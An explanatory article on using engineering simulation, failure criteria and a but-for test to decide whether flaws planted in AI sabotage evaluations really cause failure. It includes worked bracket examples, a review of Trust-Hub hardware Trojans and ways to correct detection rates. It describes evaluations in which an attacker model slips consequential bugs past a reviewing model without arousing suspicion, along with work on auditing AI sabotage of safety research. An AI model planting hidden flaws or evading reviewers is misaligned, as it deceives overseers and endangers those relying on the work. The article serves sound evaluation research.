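# Using engineering simulation to establish whether a planted design flaw causes failure

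## What does it mean for a planted flaw to cause a failure?

A sabotage evaluation tests whether an AI system could spoil the work it does for people, or whether reviewers would notice if it did. In one form, the organisers plant a flaw in a piece of work and measure how often a human or machine reviewer finds it. In another, they instruct an AI system to plant the flaw, and then they score the result. Most published examples concern software or research. In engineering design, a planted flaw might be a plate too thin for its load, a resistor of the wrong value or a pipe too narrow for its flow.

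A score for planting or catching flaws means little until someone establishes that the flaws do harm. If a change is harmless, a reviewer who passes over it has missed nothing important, and an AI system that plants it has sabotaged nothing. *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early test in which one model, the Attacker, tried to slip bugs into a codebase past another, the Defender. Anthropic considered bugs with little effect uninformative, so the Attacker won only if it inserted several consequential bugs that stayed in the code for a long time (two weeks, in the simulation) and did not look suspicious enough to trigger further inspection. It won around 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and around 1% against the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are long out of date, but later work still considers whether a flaw matters.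 *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) defines sabotage as deliberate action that would lead an experiment to a wrong headline result, pairs sabotaged projects with honest runs of the same question, and separates flaws that change that result from minor ones.

A reader's suspicion does not establish a fact. The UK AI Security Institute used a language model to flag possible cases in which four AI models had sabotaged safety research. People then read a subset of the flagged transcripts and found that every one they read was a false alarm (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

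Nobody appears to have published an AI sabotage evaluation that determines whether a flaw causes harm by simulating a structure, a flow system or a chemical plant. The nearest work comes from chip design and textbook mechanics. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is consistent, and the other changes one value or premise so that the situation cannot exist, for instance by loading a beam beyond its collapse load. Two independent methods had to agree to one part in a million on every graded answer. For three of the five problem families, OpenSees, a simulator for earthquake engineering, provided a third check that covered every planted flaw. A saboteur's flaw would be in a design rather than a problem statement, but a calculation still has to confirm it, whatever the saboteur intended.

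### From simulator to oracle

An engineering simulator is a program that solves equations for the behaviour of a physical system. The user describes the design (its shape, materials and connections) and its operating conditions, and the program returns numbers, such as stresses at thousands of points in a plate, voltages over time in a circuit, or temperatures and pressures along a pipe. These numbers alone don't establish whether the design fails, because a stress of 234 megapascals (MPa, or newtons per square millimetre) can be safe in one steel and cause failure in another.

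In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever supplies the correct answer in a test. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines it as something that takes a test and a particular revision of a program and returns the result, pass or fail, that the test should have. A simulator can do this only once its users have specified a failure criterion and load cases. A failure criterion is the condition that counts as failure, such as stress above the yield strength, at which a metal begins to deform permanently. A load case is one specified set of loads, inputs or operating conditions. The output then reduces to a yes or a no, and the simulator and its criterion together form an oracle. Changing the criterion produces a different oracle, even if the software and the design stay the same.

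Comparing a design with the original cannot establish that a planted flaw causes failure, because many sound designs also differ from the original. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduces *EngDesign*, a benchmark in which language models produce designs for tasks that have no single correct answer. The benchmark's software therefore extracts the key parameters from each answer and simulates the resulting design. A control system, for example, may pass or fail on its rise time, overshoot (how far the response swings past its target) and stability margins.

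The US rules for rotorcraft in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, set exact strength criteria at two levels of load. The structure must bear limit loads, the largest loads expected in service, without detrimental or permanent deformation. It must also bear ultimate loads, which are limit loads multiplied by a safety factor, normally 1.5, without failure. If the manufacturer proves this by static test, the structure must hold for at least three seconds. The manufacturer must show compliance for each critical loading condition. So a part can comply if it bends permanently at 1.2 times its limit load, but not if it does so at 0.9 times. An evaluation that recorded only "the part deformed" would miss this difference.

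### The margin and the but-for test

Engineers can usually put a criterion into one number, the margin:

g = R − S

The margin is g = R − S, where R is the resistance, or what the design can bear, and S is the demand that the load case places on it, in the same units. For yielding, R is the yield strength and S is the largest stress. For an overheating component, R is the highest permissible temperature and S is the temperature it reaches. The design survives while g is positive, and failure begins at g = 0. Each combination of load case and criterion has its own margin, so a design with twelve load cases and three criteria has 36 margins and passes only if all of them are positive. Both R and S carry some uncertainty, which matters most when g is small.

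A relative margin makes different kinds of design comparable. In a second study, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, set beam loads and disk speeds at chosen distances from collapse or burst. They measure this distance as m = d/c − 1, where d is the stated load or speed and c is the limit their solvers computed. If c is the resistance R and d is the demand, then m = −g/R, so a positive m marks an impossible case. Their flaws exceed the limit by 0.01% to 30%.

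A negative margin in the flawed design does not establish that the flaw produced it. The design might have failed anyway. Lawyers deal with the same problem through the but-for test, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, is by far the dominant explicit test for factual causation in tort and criminal law: but for the defendant's action, would the victim have suffered the harm? A court has to imagine the world without the act. An engineer can build it. The clean twin is the same design without the planted flaw, and the flaw causes failure in a given load case when

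g(clean twin) > 0 and g(flawed design) ≤ 0.

The runs with and without the flaw must use the same load case, failure criterion and simulator settings. Otherwise, an engineer may attribute a failure to the flaw when a coarser mesh caused it. Each run can pass or fail, so a pair of runs has four possible outcomes.

| Clean twin | Flawed design | Meaning | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The flaw causes failure in this load case | Harmful |
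| Passes | Passes | The flaw causes no failure in this load case | Inert, if the pair gives this result in every specified load case |
| Fails | Fails | The design was already inadequate, so the pair does not isolate the flaw | Undecided |
| Fails | Passes | The change improved the design in this load case, or someone made an error in setting up the runs | Undecided |

A planted flaw is "harmful" if it causes failure in at least one load case, and "inert" only if the design passes in all of them. Where people have checked for inert flaws, they have found them often enough that nobody should assume a planted flaw is harmful.

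If the clean twin already fails, the organisers should repair or discard the pair, even though the flaw may have made matters worse, say by moving g from −5 to −50, and they may want to call that harm. A reviewer who rejects the flawed design could be reacting to the original defect, and would then earn credit for catching sabotage they never saw. If the clean twin passes narrowly and a slight weakening makes it fail, the label is "harmful", because the design was weak but had not failed before the change. The common law similarly holds a defendant liable for injuring someone with an unusually thin skull.

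### A steel bracket, worked by hand

One example is a flat steel bracket that sticks out 200 mm from a wall. It is 40 mm wide and carries 500 N at its tip, roughly the weight of a 51 kg mass. The steel yields at 250 MPa. The design without the flaw is 10 mm thick, and the planted flaw makes the plate thinner.

The load bends the bracket most at the root, where it meets the wall. The bending moment there is M = 500 × 200 = 100,000 N mm. Beam theory gives the largest stress in a rectangular section of width b and thickness t as 6M/(bt²). For the clean twin, this is 600,000/(40 × 100) = 150 MPa.

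An engineer could use at least three criteria to judge whether the bracket fails. A design code might require a safety factor of 1.5 against yield, which limits the stress to 250/1.5, or about 167 MPa. A less strict criterion is yield itself, at 250 MPa. The most lenient is plastic collapse, when the plate has yielded through its whole thickness at the root and folds there. This happens once the applied moment reaches the plastic moment, which is the yield strength times bt²/4.

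| Thickness | Root stress | Plastic moment | Safety factor 1.5 | Yield | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 150 MPa | 250,000 N mm | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 8 mm | 234 MPa | 160,000 N mm | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 7 mm | 306 MPa | 122,500 N mm | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 6 mm | 417 MPa | 90,000 N mm | Fails | Fails | Fails |

(The stresses above 250 MPa are what an ideal elastic plate would carry. In real steel the stress levels off near the yield strength and the yielded zone spreads inward.)

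Setting g to zero and solving for thickness gives a minimum of 9.49 mm to meet the safety factor, 7.75 mm to avoid yield and 6.32 mm to avoid collapse. An 8 mm plate therefore fails the first criterion and passes the other two. The calculation doesn't determine which criterion is right. A design code's safety factor is a reasonable choice, because engineers have to design to it and a competent reviewer should object to a breach. But an evaluation that uses it shows only that the flaw violates the code, so it should not report that the bracket would break. It is safest to choose the criterion before planting the flaw and to publish the margins under all three.

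The kind of load matters as much as its size. Suppose we replace the fixed weight hanging from the bracket with a neighbouring part that forces the tip down by 3.5 mm. Bending stress now rises with thickness, because a thicker plate is stiffer and resists the same movement more strongly. With an elastic modulus of 210,000 MPa, typical for steel, the 10 mm plate would reach 276 MPa and yield, while the 8 mm plate would reach 221 MPa and survive. The clean twin would then fail and the flawed design would pass, even though nobody had made a mistake.

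Unstated assumptions can have the same effect as a change of criterion. In the second study by Yang and Wang, each beam changes from one cross-section to another at a support, and standard theory takes the strength there from the weaker section. If a reader assumes the stronger one, 14 of the 20 beam flaws in the main set disappear. Rounding can also remove small flaws. Every main-set beam flaw up to 3% beyond collapse became feasible for some input values that round to the printed ones, while those at 10% or more stayed impossible at every combination of rounding extremes that Yang and Wang tried. A usable criterion therefore includes the modelling rules, and a planted flaw that exceeds the limit by a wide margin is more useful than one that barely exceeds it.

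### Several flaws, and rare loads

The but-for test has a well-known weakness when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose the bracket fails if it yields, and two flaws are planted in it. The plate is thinned to 7 mm, and the steel is replaced with one that yields at 140 MPa. The thin plate would fail even in the original steel, because the stress would be 306 MPa and that steel yields at 250 MPa. The weak steel would fail even at the original thickness, where the stress is 150 MPa. The bracket would therefore still yield if either flaw were removed, so on a strict reading of the test, neither flaw caused the failure.

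Suppose instead that the plate is thinned only to 8 mm and the steel yields at 200 MPa. Either change alone is safe. Thinning the plate raises the stress to 234 MPa, which is below the original steel's yield strength of 250 MPa, and the weaker steel can carry the 150 MPa stress in the original plate. With both changes, the 234 MPa stress exceeds the 200 MPa yield strength, and the bracket yields. Someone who adds the flaws to the clean twin one at a time will therefore conclude that neither flaw causes failure, while someone who removes them one at a time from the finished design will conclude that both are necessary.

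Courts generally impose liability in both situations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even though the first is a problem for the official test. Philosophers have tried to repair the definition. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) sets out a version, following Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in which something is a cause if the outcome depends on it either in the actual circumstances or under certain contingencies. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) mentions, among later refinements, an approach that treats a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

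Under a test based on sufficient sets, a flaw is harmful if some combination of the planted flaws that includes it makes the design fail, and the same combination without it passes. The 7 mm plate and the 140 MPa steel are each harmful because either one causes failure by itself. The 8 mm plate and the 200 MPa steel are both harmful because the design fails only when it has both. The test also works when any two of three flaws are enough to cause failure, so that no single flaw is necessary. With only one flaw, it reduces to the ordinary but-for test. The drawback is the number of runs, because k flaws give 2^k designs to simulate in every load case, which is four designs for two flaws and 32 for five. Planting one flaw per design avoids this problem but makes the designs somewhat less realistic.

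Sometimes one cause acts before another can. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's shatters it before Billy's arrives. Similarly, if a bracket's weak bolt shears at 300 N, the load never reaches the 408 N at which its 7 mm plate would yield. Courts, which decide who should pay for an accident, assign liability only for the cause that acted first. An evaluation should still label both flaws harmful, because the label describes what a flaw would do if it stayed in the design. A reviewer who finds the bolt but misses the plate has approved a bracket that will yield at its working load of 500 N.

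Whether a flaw causes failure can depend on which rare loads the evaluation includes. By the yield criterion, the flaw in the 8 mm bracket is inert at 500 N. If the specification includes an occasional load of 600 N, perhaps from someone leaning on the bracket, the stress is 180 MPa in the clean twin and 281 MPa in the thinner plate, and the same flaw becomes harmful. The 8 mm plate yields at 533 N and the 10 mm plate at 833 N, so any load between those values makes only the flawed bracket fail. Almost any weakening has some load that does this, so an evaluator who can choose the load after the flaw is known can classify almost any flaw as harmful.

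The defence is to fix the list of load cases in advance, based on the design's requirements. The rotorcraft rules do this by defining limit loads as the largest loads expected in service. The law draws a similar but looser boundary, since defendants are not liable for harm that came about through a freak coincidence, even if it would not have happened without their conduct. A flaw is harmful if it causes failure under any load on the list, even a rare storm, and inert if it causes failure only under loads the design was not required to bear. The record should give the load list along with the label.

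### Where a label can come from

Simulation is the most repeatable source of labels. It runs both twins under identical conditions and gives a signed margin, which shows how far a design was from the other verdict. Its weakness is that the label depends on every simplification in the model. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airplane structures, *Proof of Structure* (2014), accepts standard formulas where the load paths are well defined, which would cover the bracket. For complex structures in modern aircraft, it considers finite-element models, which divide a part into many small pieces, reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them.

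Expert judgment is quick and covers matters that a stress calculation leaves out, such as whether anyone could assemble or inspect the part, but experts disagree. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* acknowledges that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. For the 8 mm bracket, two engineers could do the same correct arithmetic and reach opposite verdicts because one applies the design code and the other considers yield. Experts can also make mistakes. Yang and Wang justify checking their own answer keys partly by citing an audit of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a widely used benchmark of difficult questions, that revised almost half of its items.

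A physical test is the most direct way to find out whether a flaw causes failure, because the part either holds or does not. But testing is slow and destructive. The FAA calls proof by test alone impractical in most cases. It notes that loading a structure to its ultimate load often deforms it permanently, so the number of specimens limits how many load conditions can be tested. The material also varies slightly between specimens of the same design. To allow for this, the FAA suggests raising the flight loads by a factor of 1.15 when a manufacturer relies only on tests for a metal flight structure with a single load path. Variation of that size could hide the effect of a small planted flaw or be mistaken for it. A test result also doesn't automatically override an analysis that disagrees with it. The FAA expects an investigation of the specimen, the loads and the calculation, even if the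 part did not break.

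## What happens when nobody checks that planted flaws do harm?

The best-documented case comes from chip security. For more than a decade, researchers have tested detection methods on Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits whose makers planted *hardware Trojans*, or malicious additions, in ordinary chip designs. A Trojan usually has a trigger, which activates under some rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage, such as leaking an encryption key. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, explains that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind, so researchers had to work with invented ones. Trust-Hub (2023) recorded 36 downloads a day between July 2020 and March 2023 and listed the Trojans among its top categories.

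Krieg noticed odd behaviour while running experiments on these circuits and reviewed 83 of the 106 designs, checking each for four properties.

- *Correctness*: the circuit does what its specifications describe, including the secret one that only the attacker would know, and follows good design practice.
- *Maliciousness*: the planted part compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, and the attacker can set it off on purpose.
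- *Stealthiness*: it stays hidden during design and testing, and is very unlikely to go off by accident.
- *Persistence*: it survives synthesis, the step in which software turns a circuit's source code into a network of logic gates, and the routine optimisation that goes with it.

The review compared each design's files and top-level structure with the original's, checked its simulated behaviour against both specifications, and ended with a reading of the source code. Three designs had all four properties required to count as effective.

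### What the other designs do

It would be wrong to conclude that the other 80 are harmless. Some of the defects remove the harm, but others only make the Trojan easy to notice, or lie in the host design around it. Even mixed tabs and spaces count against stealthiness. The table below sorts the designs by their main defect. Krieg scored the four properties and not harm as such, so the last column is an inference from his scores and descriptions. (The total is 82 because his results list that many, although he gives the number as 83.)

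| Designs | Main defect | Does the planted part do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | The planted function does not survive synthesis as specified | Often not, though some may misfire |
| 22 | Gate-level Trojans whose triggers Krieg mostly could not set off or verify | Unknown, and not if the trigger can never fire |
| 13 | The host design is faulty or incomplete | Probably, but the clean twin already fails |
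| 6 | The change corrupts encrypted output for no clear purpose | Yes, if wrong output counts as failure |
| 2 | The Trojan is too easy to notice | Yes |
| 3 | None | Yes |

The 22 gate-level designs show that hiding a trigger in a circuit can prevent it from ever firing. An automatic analysis had placed most of these triggers in the least active parts of the circuit, where the signals needed to set them off may never occur together. Krieg looked for values that would set the triggers off using a SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs satisfying a logical condition, and found none in almost all cases.

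Ten of the 13 designs with faulty hosts are versions of a serial port. Their Trojans mostly work, but the original port cannot send data, so the but-for test leaves each pair of original and altered designs undecided. Repairing the host would probably change the label to harmful. The six designs with corrupted output show that malice and harm differ. They alter the last bit of the encrypted text, and Krieg marked them as non-malicious because he could not see what an attacker would gain, but an engineer who requires correct encryption would label them harmful.

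The share of harmful designs therefore depends on questions the review left open. Five of the 82 designs (6%) have a working host and a working malicious function, and adding the six with corrupted output makes 11 (13%). If all 22 doubtful triggers could fire, the count would be 33 (40%), and if someone also repaired the 13 hosts, it would be 46 (56%). None of these counts includes the 36 designs that fail persistence, though such designs aren't always inert.

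### A Trojan that changes in synthesis

AES-T800 is one of those 36. Its host encrypts data with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. According to its documentation, the Trojan leaks the secret key through a covert channel after a particular sequence of inputs.

When Krieg simulated the source code, the trigger signal stayed at 0 until the sequence had arrived and then went to 1, as specified. When he synthesised the design and simulated the resulting gates with the same inputs, the trigger went to 1 as soon as the circuit came out of reset, before any of the sequence had arrived. The trigger has to store which inputs have arrived. Its source code describes that memory in a way that makes synthesis tools build latches, which can change whenever their inputs do, instead of flip-flops, which change only on a clock tick. The source-code simulation did not reproduce this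 difference.

A second problem is that the payload sends its signal through an output that the original design lacks. Someone who bought the design and followed its data sheet would have no reason to connect that output. If it stays unconnected, the synthesis software can treat the whole malicious circuit as unused and delete it.

The same planted flaw can therefore lead to three different conclusions. In the source code, it is harmful once triggered. After synthesis with the extra output connected, it is always active, which would make it much easier to find in ordinary testing. Krieg did not try to recover key bits from the signal, so the leak is unproven even in this case. After synthesis without the connection, the flaw is inert. Only the two synthesized versions could be manufactured, but an evaluator who simulated only the source code would have concluded that the flaw was harmful once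 triggered.

The persistence test was also lenient. Krieg counted a Trojan as persistent if it survived the first stage of synthesis. Krieg did not map the designs to a particular manufacturing technology, a step that might have removed more Trojans.

### Warnings, and what researchers did with them

Some of these problems had been reported years earlier. Slayback (2015), in *A Computer Scientist's Evaluation of Publically Available Hardware Trojan Benchmarks*, described difficulties in synthesising and simulating the circuits and offered repairs where he could. In two AES designs the planted module had no output, and his design software would not show its contents until he added one. *An improved AES Hardware Trojan benchmark to validate Trojan detection schemes* (2015) judged 19 of the 21 AES Trojans then available to be weak because the standard steps of chip design expose them. It proposed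 a redesign to make the Trojans stronger test cases, but its criticism was about concealment, which is a separate issue from whether the Trojans did any harm after synthesis.

Meanwhile, other researchers kept using the designs. The evaluation of VeriTrust, a detection method published in 2015, included a family of four microcontrollers. Krieg's review found that none of their four Trojans survived synthesis intact, and he suggested that some published experiments might need repeating with improved circuits. In *Trojan Playground*, Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2023) repeated his finding and also complained that flaws in how people insert Trojans lead others to tune their detectors to unrealistic cases.

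The maintainers of Trust-Hub do not seem to have released a corrected version or replied publicly, and studies published in 2026 still rely on its labels. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) used 30 Trust-Hub circuits to train and test programs that flag suspicious gates. One program found 69% of the gates labelled as part of a Trojan, and 48% of the gates it flagged had that label.

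*Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 16 gate-level designs from five host families. Krieg had reported problems with the triggers in all five. Xiao and colleagues were careful in other ways. They checked their models of 66 types of logic cell with hundreds of test inputs, documented special handling for three files and excluded a fourth because its wiring was ambiguous. They were studying a different weakness of the Trust-Hub collection, which is that many of its designs share a host. One detector had an F1 score, which combines missed gates and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, of 0.91 when gates from the same host could appear in both training and test data. It scored 0.46 when they held back every version of a host for testing.

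Both studies are right to call these gates Trojan gates, because someone planted them. A program that finds them has found planted logic, but that doesn't mean it would find 69% of the logic that can cause harm, because nobody knows how much of the planted logic is harmful.

A newer test set removes one of the defects. For a 2025 contest at the chip-design conference ICCAD, Cadence supplied labelled gate networks, some containing one of ten types of Trojan and some clean. The Trojans were inserted in the source code, and the labels apply to the gates that synthesis produced, so a function that synthesis deleted would leave nothing to label. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) presents simple rules for recognising the ten types, which scored an average of 2.957 out of 3 on the designs that contained a Trojan. But a label on surviving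 gates shows only that the Trojan is present, because a trigger that can never fire also leaves its gates behind.

The direct remedy is to record a witness, which is an input that triggers the flaw and the output that proves the damage. Krieg recommends that anyone who publishes a Trojan also publish a test that demonstrates it. For a bracket or a pipe, the witness would be a load case in which the flawed design fails but the same design without the flaw passes.

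### Changes that alter nothing

Software testers met the same problem long before anyone planted flaws to test AI systems. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "not equal to", and runs the program's tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. A test that fails is said to kill the mutant. If every test passes, the tests may be too weak, or the change may have made no difference to what the program does. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of 1 while the counter is less than 10 does the same thing if the condition becomes "not equal to 10". Testers call such a copy an *equivalent mutant*, and no test can kill it.

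Equivalent mutants lower the score because no test can catch them. Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants, 20 of them equivalent, and the tests catch 72. The score is 72%, but the tests caught 90% of the 80 mutants that could be caught.

No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P and then prints 1, and a mutant of that second program that prints 2 instead. If P eventually stops, the two versions print different numbers, but if P runs forever, neither reaches the print instruction and they are equivalent. A procedure that always recognised equivalent mutants could therefore tell us whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

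This proof doesn't apply to digital circuits because they have a finite number of states, so a complete check is possible in principle. In practice, there may be too many cases to try. A single 128-bit input, like the one in AES-T800, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. SAT solvers can often get an answer without trying them all, but when a solver finds no suitable input, it may have proved that none exists or it may have run out of time. Krieg concludes that the triggers could not fire, but doesn't say which of these happened.

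The question is usually easier for engineering designs, because a flaw can be inert without being equivalent. Thinning the bracket to 8 mm raises its stress, but the flaw is inert at 500 N by the yield criterion. If the list of load cases is fixed, a finite number of runs is enough to determine whether a flaw is inert, provided each run finishes and its result is accurate enough.

### How inert flaws distort a detection rate

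Suppose a share h of the planted flaws is harmful and the rest are inert. Reviewers catch a share a of the harmful ones and a share b of the inert ones. If nobody separates the two groups, the measured detection rate D is

D = h × a + (1 − h) × b.

Treating D as the rate for harmful flaws gives an error of D − a = (1 − h)(b − a). The error can be positive or negative, because reviewers may find inert flaws easier or harder to catch than harmful ones. The table gives two cases, each with 100 flaws, of which 60 are harmful.

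| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful flaws caught | 48 of 60 (80%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Inert flaws caught | 8 of 40 (20%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Measured detection rate | 56% | 66% |
| Harmful flaws missed | 12 | 30 |

Reviewer B has the better measured rate but lets through two and a half times as many harmful flaws, so someone choosing between the two reviewers on that rate would choose the wrong one.

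Reviewer A might be an engineer who checks whether a design works and ignores changes that don't matter, while Reviewer B might look for anything out of place. All 36 Trust-Hub designs that fail persistence also fail stealthiness, which is some reason to expect the second pattern. Many of them add files, modules or connections that a careful buyer would notice, so the circuits least likely to work as intended are often among the easiest to spot.

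The detection method also matters. A tester who feeds inputs to the chip to set off a Trojan can never catch one whose trigger cannot fire, so b is zero for that tester. A program that examines the wiring can still recognise such a Trojan, so on a set with many of them it will look better than the tester even if the two are equally good at catching Trojans that work.

The same confusion affects tests in which an AI system plants the flaws. If reviewer A missed 44 of its 100 flaws and reviewer B missed 34, its sabotage would look more successful against A, even though 32 of the 44 flaws that A missed were inert. If the organisers can simulate only some of the designs, they can count the harmful flaws that escaped by simulating the designs whose flaws were missed. To calculate a detection rate for harmful flaws, they also need to know how many of the caught flaws were harmful.

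### Correcting the score

If the organisers know h and b, they can rearrange the formula:

a = (D − (1 − h) × b) / h.

They can measure b by planting some changes that they have confirmed to be inert and counting how often reviewers object. If they know only h, they get a range for the detection rate on harmful flaws, because b could be anything from 0 to 1. That range can be wide. In the study by Whitten and colleagues, for example, 69% of the labelled gates were found. If 60% of all the labelled gates belonged to Trojans that can do harm, the detection rate for the harmful ones could be anywhere from 49% to 100%. If fewer than 30% did, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

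Usually h is unknown too, and the organisers have to estimate it with an imperfect check. They can correct the estimate if they know the check's error rates. Suppose a quick simulation labels 90% of harmful flaws as harmful, but also 10% of inert ones. If it labels 58 of 100 flaws as harmful, then 0.58 = 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h), which gives h = 0.6. Of the 58 flaws labelled harmful, 54 should really be harmful, as should 6 of the 42 labelled inert.

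Now suppose the reviewers caught 44 of the 58 and 12 of the 42. This gives two equations:

54a + 4b = 44

6a + 36b = 12

The solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the rates for Reviewer A. Without the correction, the detection rate for the 58 flaws labelled harmful would have been 44/58, or 76%.

The correction becomes unreliable when the check is poor. One more lucky catch among the 58 flaws would have raised the estimate of a by about 2 percentage points. With a check that labels 60% of harmful flaws and 40% of inert ones as harmful, one extra catch in the group labelled harmful would raise the estimate by 5 points. If the check is no better than a coin toss, the two equations carry the same information, so they have no single solution.

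Error rates may also change from one set of flaws to another. A simulation that identified 90% of the harmful flaws in a set of grossly undersized brackets may do much worse on brackets that are barely too thin.

A more serious failure occurs when the flaws that the check mislabels are also the ones that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose that of 60 harmful flaws, 30 are obvious and 30 are subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, so the true catch rate for harmful flaws is 60%. The check labels all the obvious flaws as harmful, but only 12 of the subtle ones. It also labels 4 of the 40 inert flaws as harmful, and reviewers catch 20% of inert flaws whatever their label. Even if the organisers know exactly that the check misses 30% of harmful flaws overall and wrongly labels 10% of inert ones, the same calculation gives a = 75%, which is 15 points too high. It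 also gives b = −2.5%, which is impossible and so reveals the mistake here, but an impossible value would not appear every time.

In engineering design, subtle flaws are likely to be both mislabeled and missed more often than obvious ones. A small flaw tends to leave the margin close to zero, where a modest simulation error can reverse the label, and it gives a reviewer less to notice. Measuring average error rates more precisely would not help. A safer method is to draw a random sample of the flaws, label each one using the most trustworthy check available, and calculate the detection rate from those that prove harmful. The sample will be small and the estimate uncertain, but it won't depend on assuming that subtle and obvious flaws are equally likely to be mislabeled.

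## How does finite-element analysis decide whether a structure fails?

A single formula gave the stress in the steel bracket, but most real parts have holes, ribs and curved surfaces for which no such formula exists. Finite-element analysis divides a part into many small pieces, called elements, each simple enough to describe with a few numbers. It then solves the equations for all the elements together to calculate displacements and stresses. Whether these results lead to the right label depends on how the analyst built the model and whether the chosen type of analysis can represent the failure that the flaw causes.

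### From drawing to verdict

The analyst starts with the shape of the part, usually from a computer-aided design file. Many analysts delete small holes and fillets (rounded inner corners) because these details slow the calculation and rarely affect the overall behaviour. If the planted flaw is one of these details, deleting it makes the models of the flawed and unflawed designs identical, so the flaw appears to have no effect.

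Meshing software then divides the shape into elements that meet at points called nodes. Within each element, displacement can vary only in a simple way, such as linearly between nodes. Elements much larger than a notch or void therefore can't reproduce the stress around it.

The material law relates stress to deformation. For a metal that stays elastic, it needs only the elastic modulus, which measures stiffness, and Poisson's ratio, which measures how much the metal narrows as it stretches. Weak and strong steels have nearly the same values for both, so swapping one for the other hardly changes the computed stresses. The flaw appears only when the analyst compares those stresses with the yield strength of the steel actually used, so an analyst who takes the yield strength from the original drawing will miss it.

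The analyst also specifies the supports and the loads. For a beam of length L under an evenly spread load of w per unit length, the largest bending moment is wL²/12 if the ends cannot rotate and wL²/8, which is 50% larger, if they rotate freely. Real connections fall between these two cases, so an analyst who assumes rigid ends could pass a beam that would yield in service.

The program can now calculate the displacements. Suppose a steel bar 200 mm long sticks out of a wall, and a force of 10,000 N pulls on its free end. The half nearest the wall has a cross-section of 100 mm² and the other half has 50 mm². Two elements are enough for this problem. Each acts as a spring whose stiffness is its elastic modulus times its area, divided by its length, which gives 210,000 N/mm for the thick half and 105,000 N/mm for the thin one. If the step between the halves moves by u₁ and the free end by u₂,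 balancing the forces at those two points gives

315,000 u₁ − 105,000 u₂ = 0

−105,000 u₁ + 105,000 u₂ = 10,000.

Engineers write this as K u = f, where K is the table of stiffnesses, u the list of unknown displacements and f the list of loads. The solution is u₁ = 0.048 mm and u₂ = 0.143 mm. A model of a real part can have millions of unknowns, but a linear analysis still solves equations of this form.

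The program calculates the stress in each element by dividing the element's stretch by its length and multiplying by the elastic modulus. The stress is 100 MPa in the thick half and 200 MPa in the thin half. Stresses are usually less accurate than displacements because they are calculated from differences between displacements. Many programs average the stresses of neighbouring elements before displaying them, which can lower a local peak.

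The last step is to apply the failure criterion. If the steel yields at 250 MPa, the margin is 50 MPa. A planted flaw that narrowed the thin half to 38 mm² would raise the stress there to 263 MPa and make the margin negative.

In a solid part, each point carries stresses in several directions at once, so the analyst has to combine them into one number. The most common choice for metals is the von Mises stress:

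σ = √(½[(σ₁ − σ₂)² + (σ₂ − σ₃)² + (σ₃ − σ₁)²]),

where σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are the principal stresses, the direct stresses along the three perpendicular directions in which there is no shear. An older alternative, the Tresca stress, is the difference between the largest and smallest of the three. The choice can change the label. In a twisted shaft with a shear stress of 135 MPa, the von Mises stress is 234 MPa and the Tresca stress is 270 MPa, so a steel that yields at 250 MPa passes by one criterion and fails by the other.

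### Choosing the analysis

A linear static analysis, like the one for the bar, shows where a part first yields. Parts also fail in other ways, and each type of failure needs its own method.

| Question | Analysis | The design fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Does any point start to deform permanently? | Linear static | The combined stress reaches the yield strength |
| Does a slender part bow sideways or snap into another shape? | Eigenvalue buckling, or nonlinear analysis | The load reaches the level at which the shape becomes unstable |
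| Does the structure fold? | Limit analysis | The load reaches the plastic collapse load |
| Does it survive repeated loading? | Stress-life | It lasts fewer cycles than the design requires |
| Does a crack spread? | Crack growth and fracture mechanics | The crack reaches its critical size too soon |

A linear static analysis can miss a flaw that causes buckling. Suppose a straight steel strut, 1,000 mm long and 20 mm square, carries a compressive load of 40,000 N. Its ends are free to rotate, and the planted flaw is the removal of a brace that would hold it in place at mid-height. The stress is 100 MPa with or without the brace, so the analysis shows the same comfortable margin for both designs. But the buckling load depends on the brace. Euler's formula for it is π²EI/L², where E is the elastic modulus, I measures the cross-section's resistance to bending and L is the length between supports.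 The buckling load is about 110,500 N with the brace but only 27,600 N without it, so the unbraced strut would buckle under its working load.

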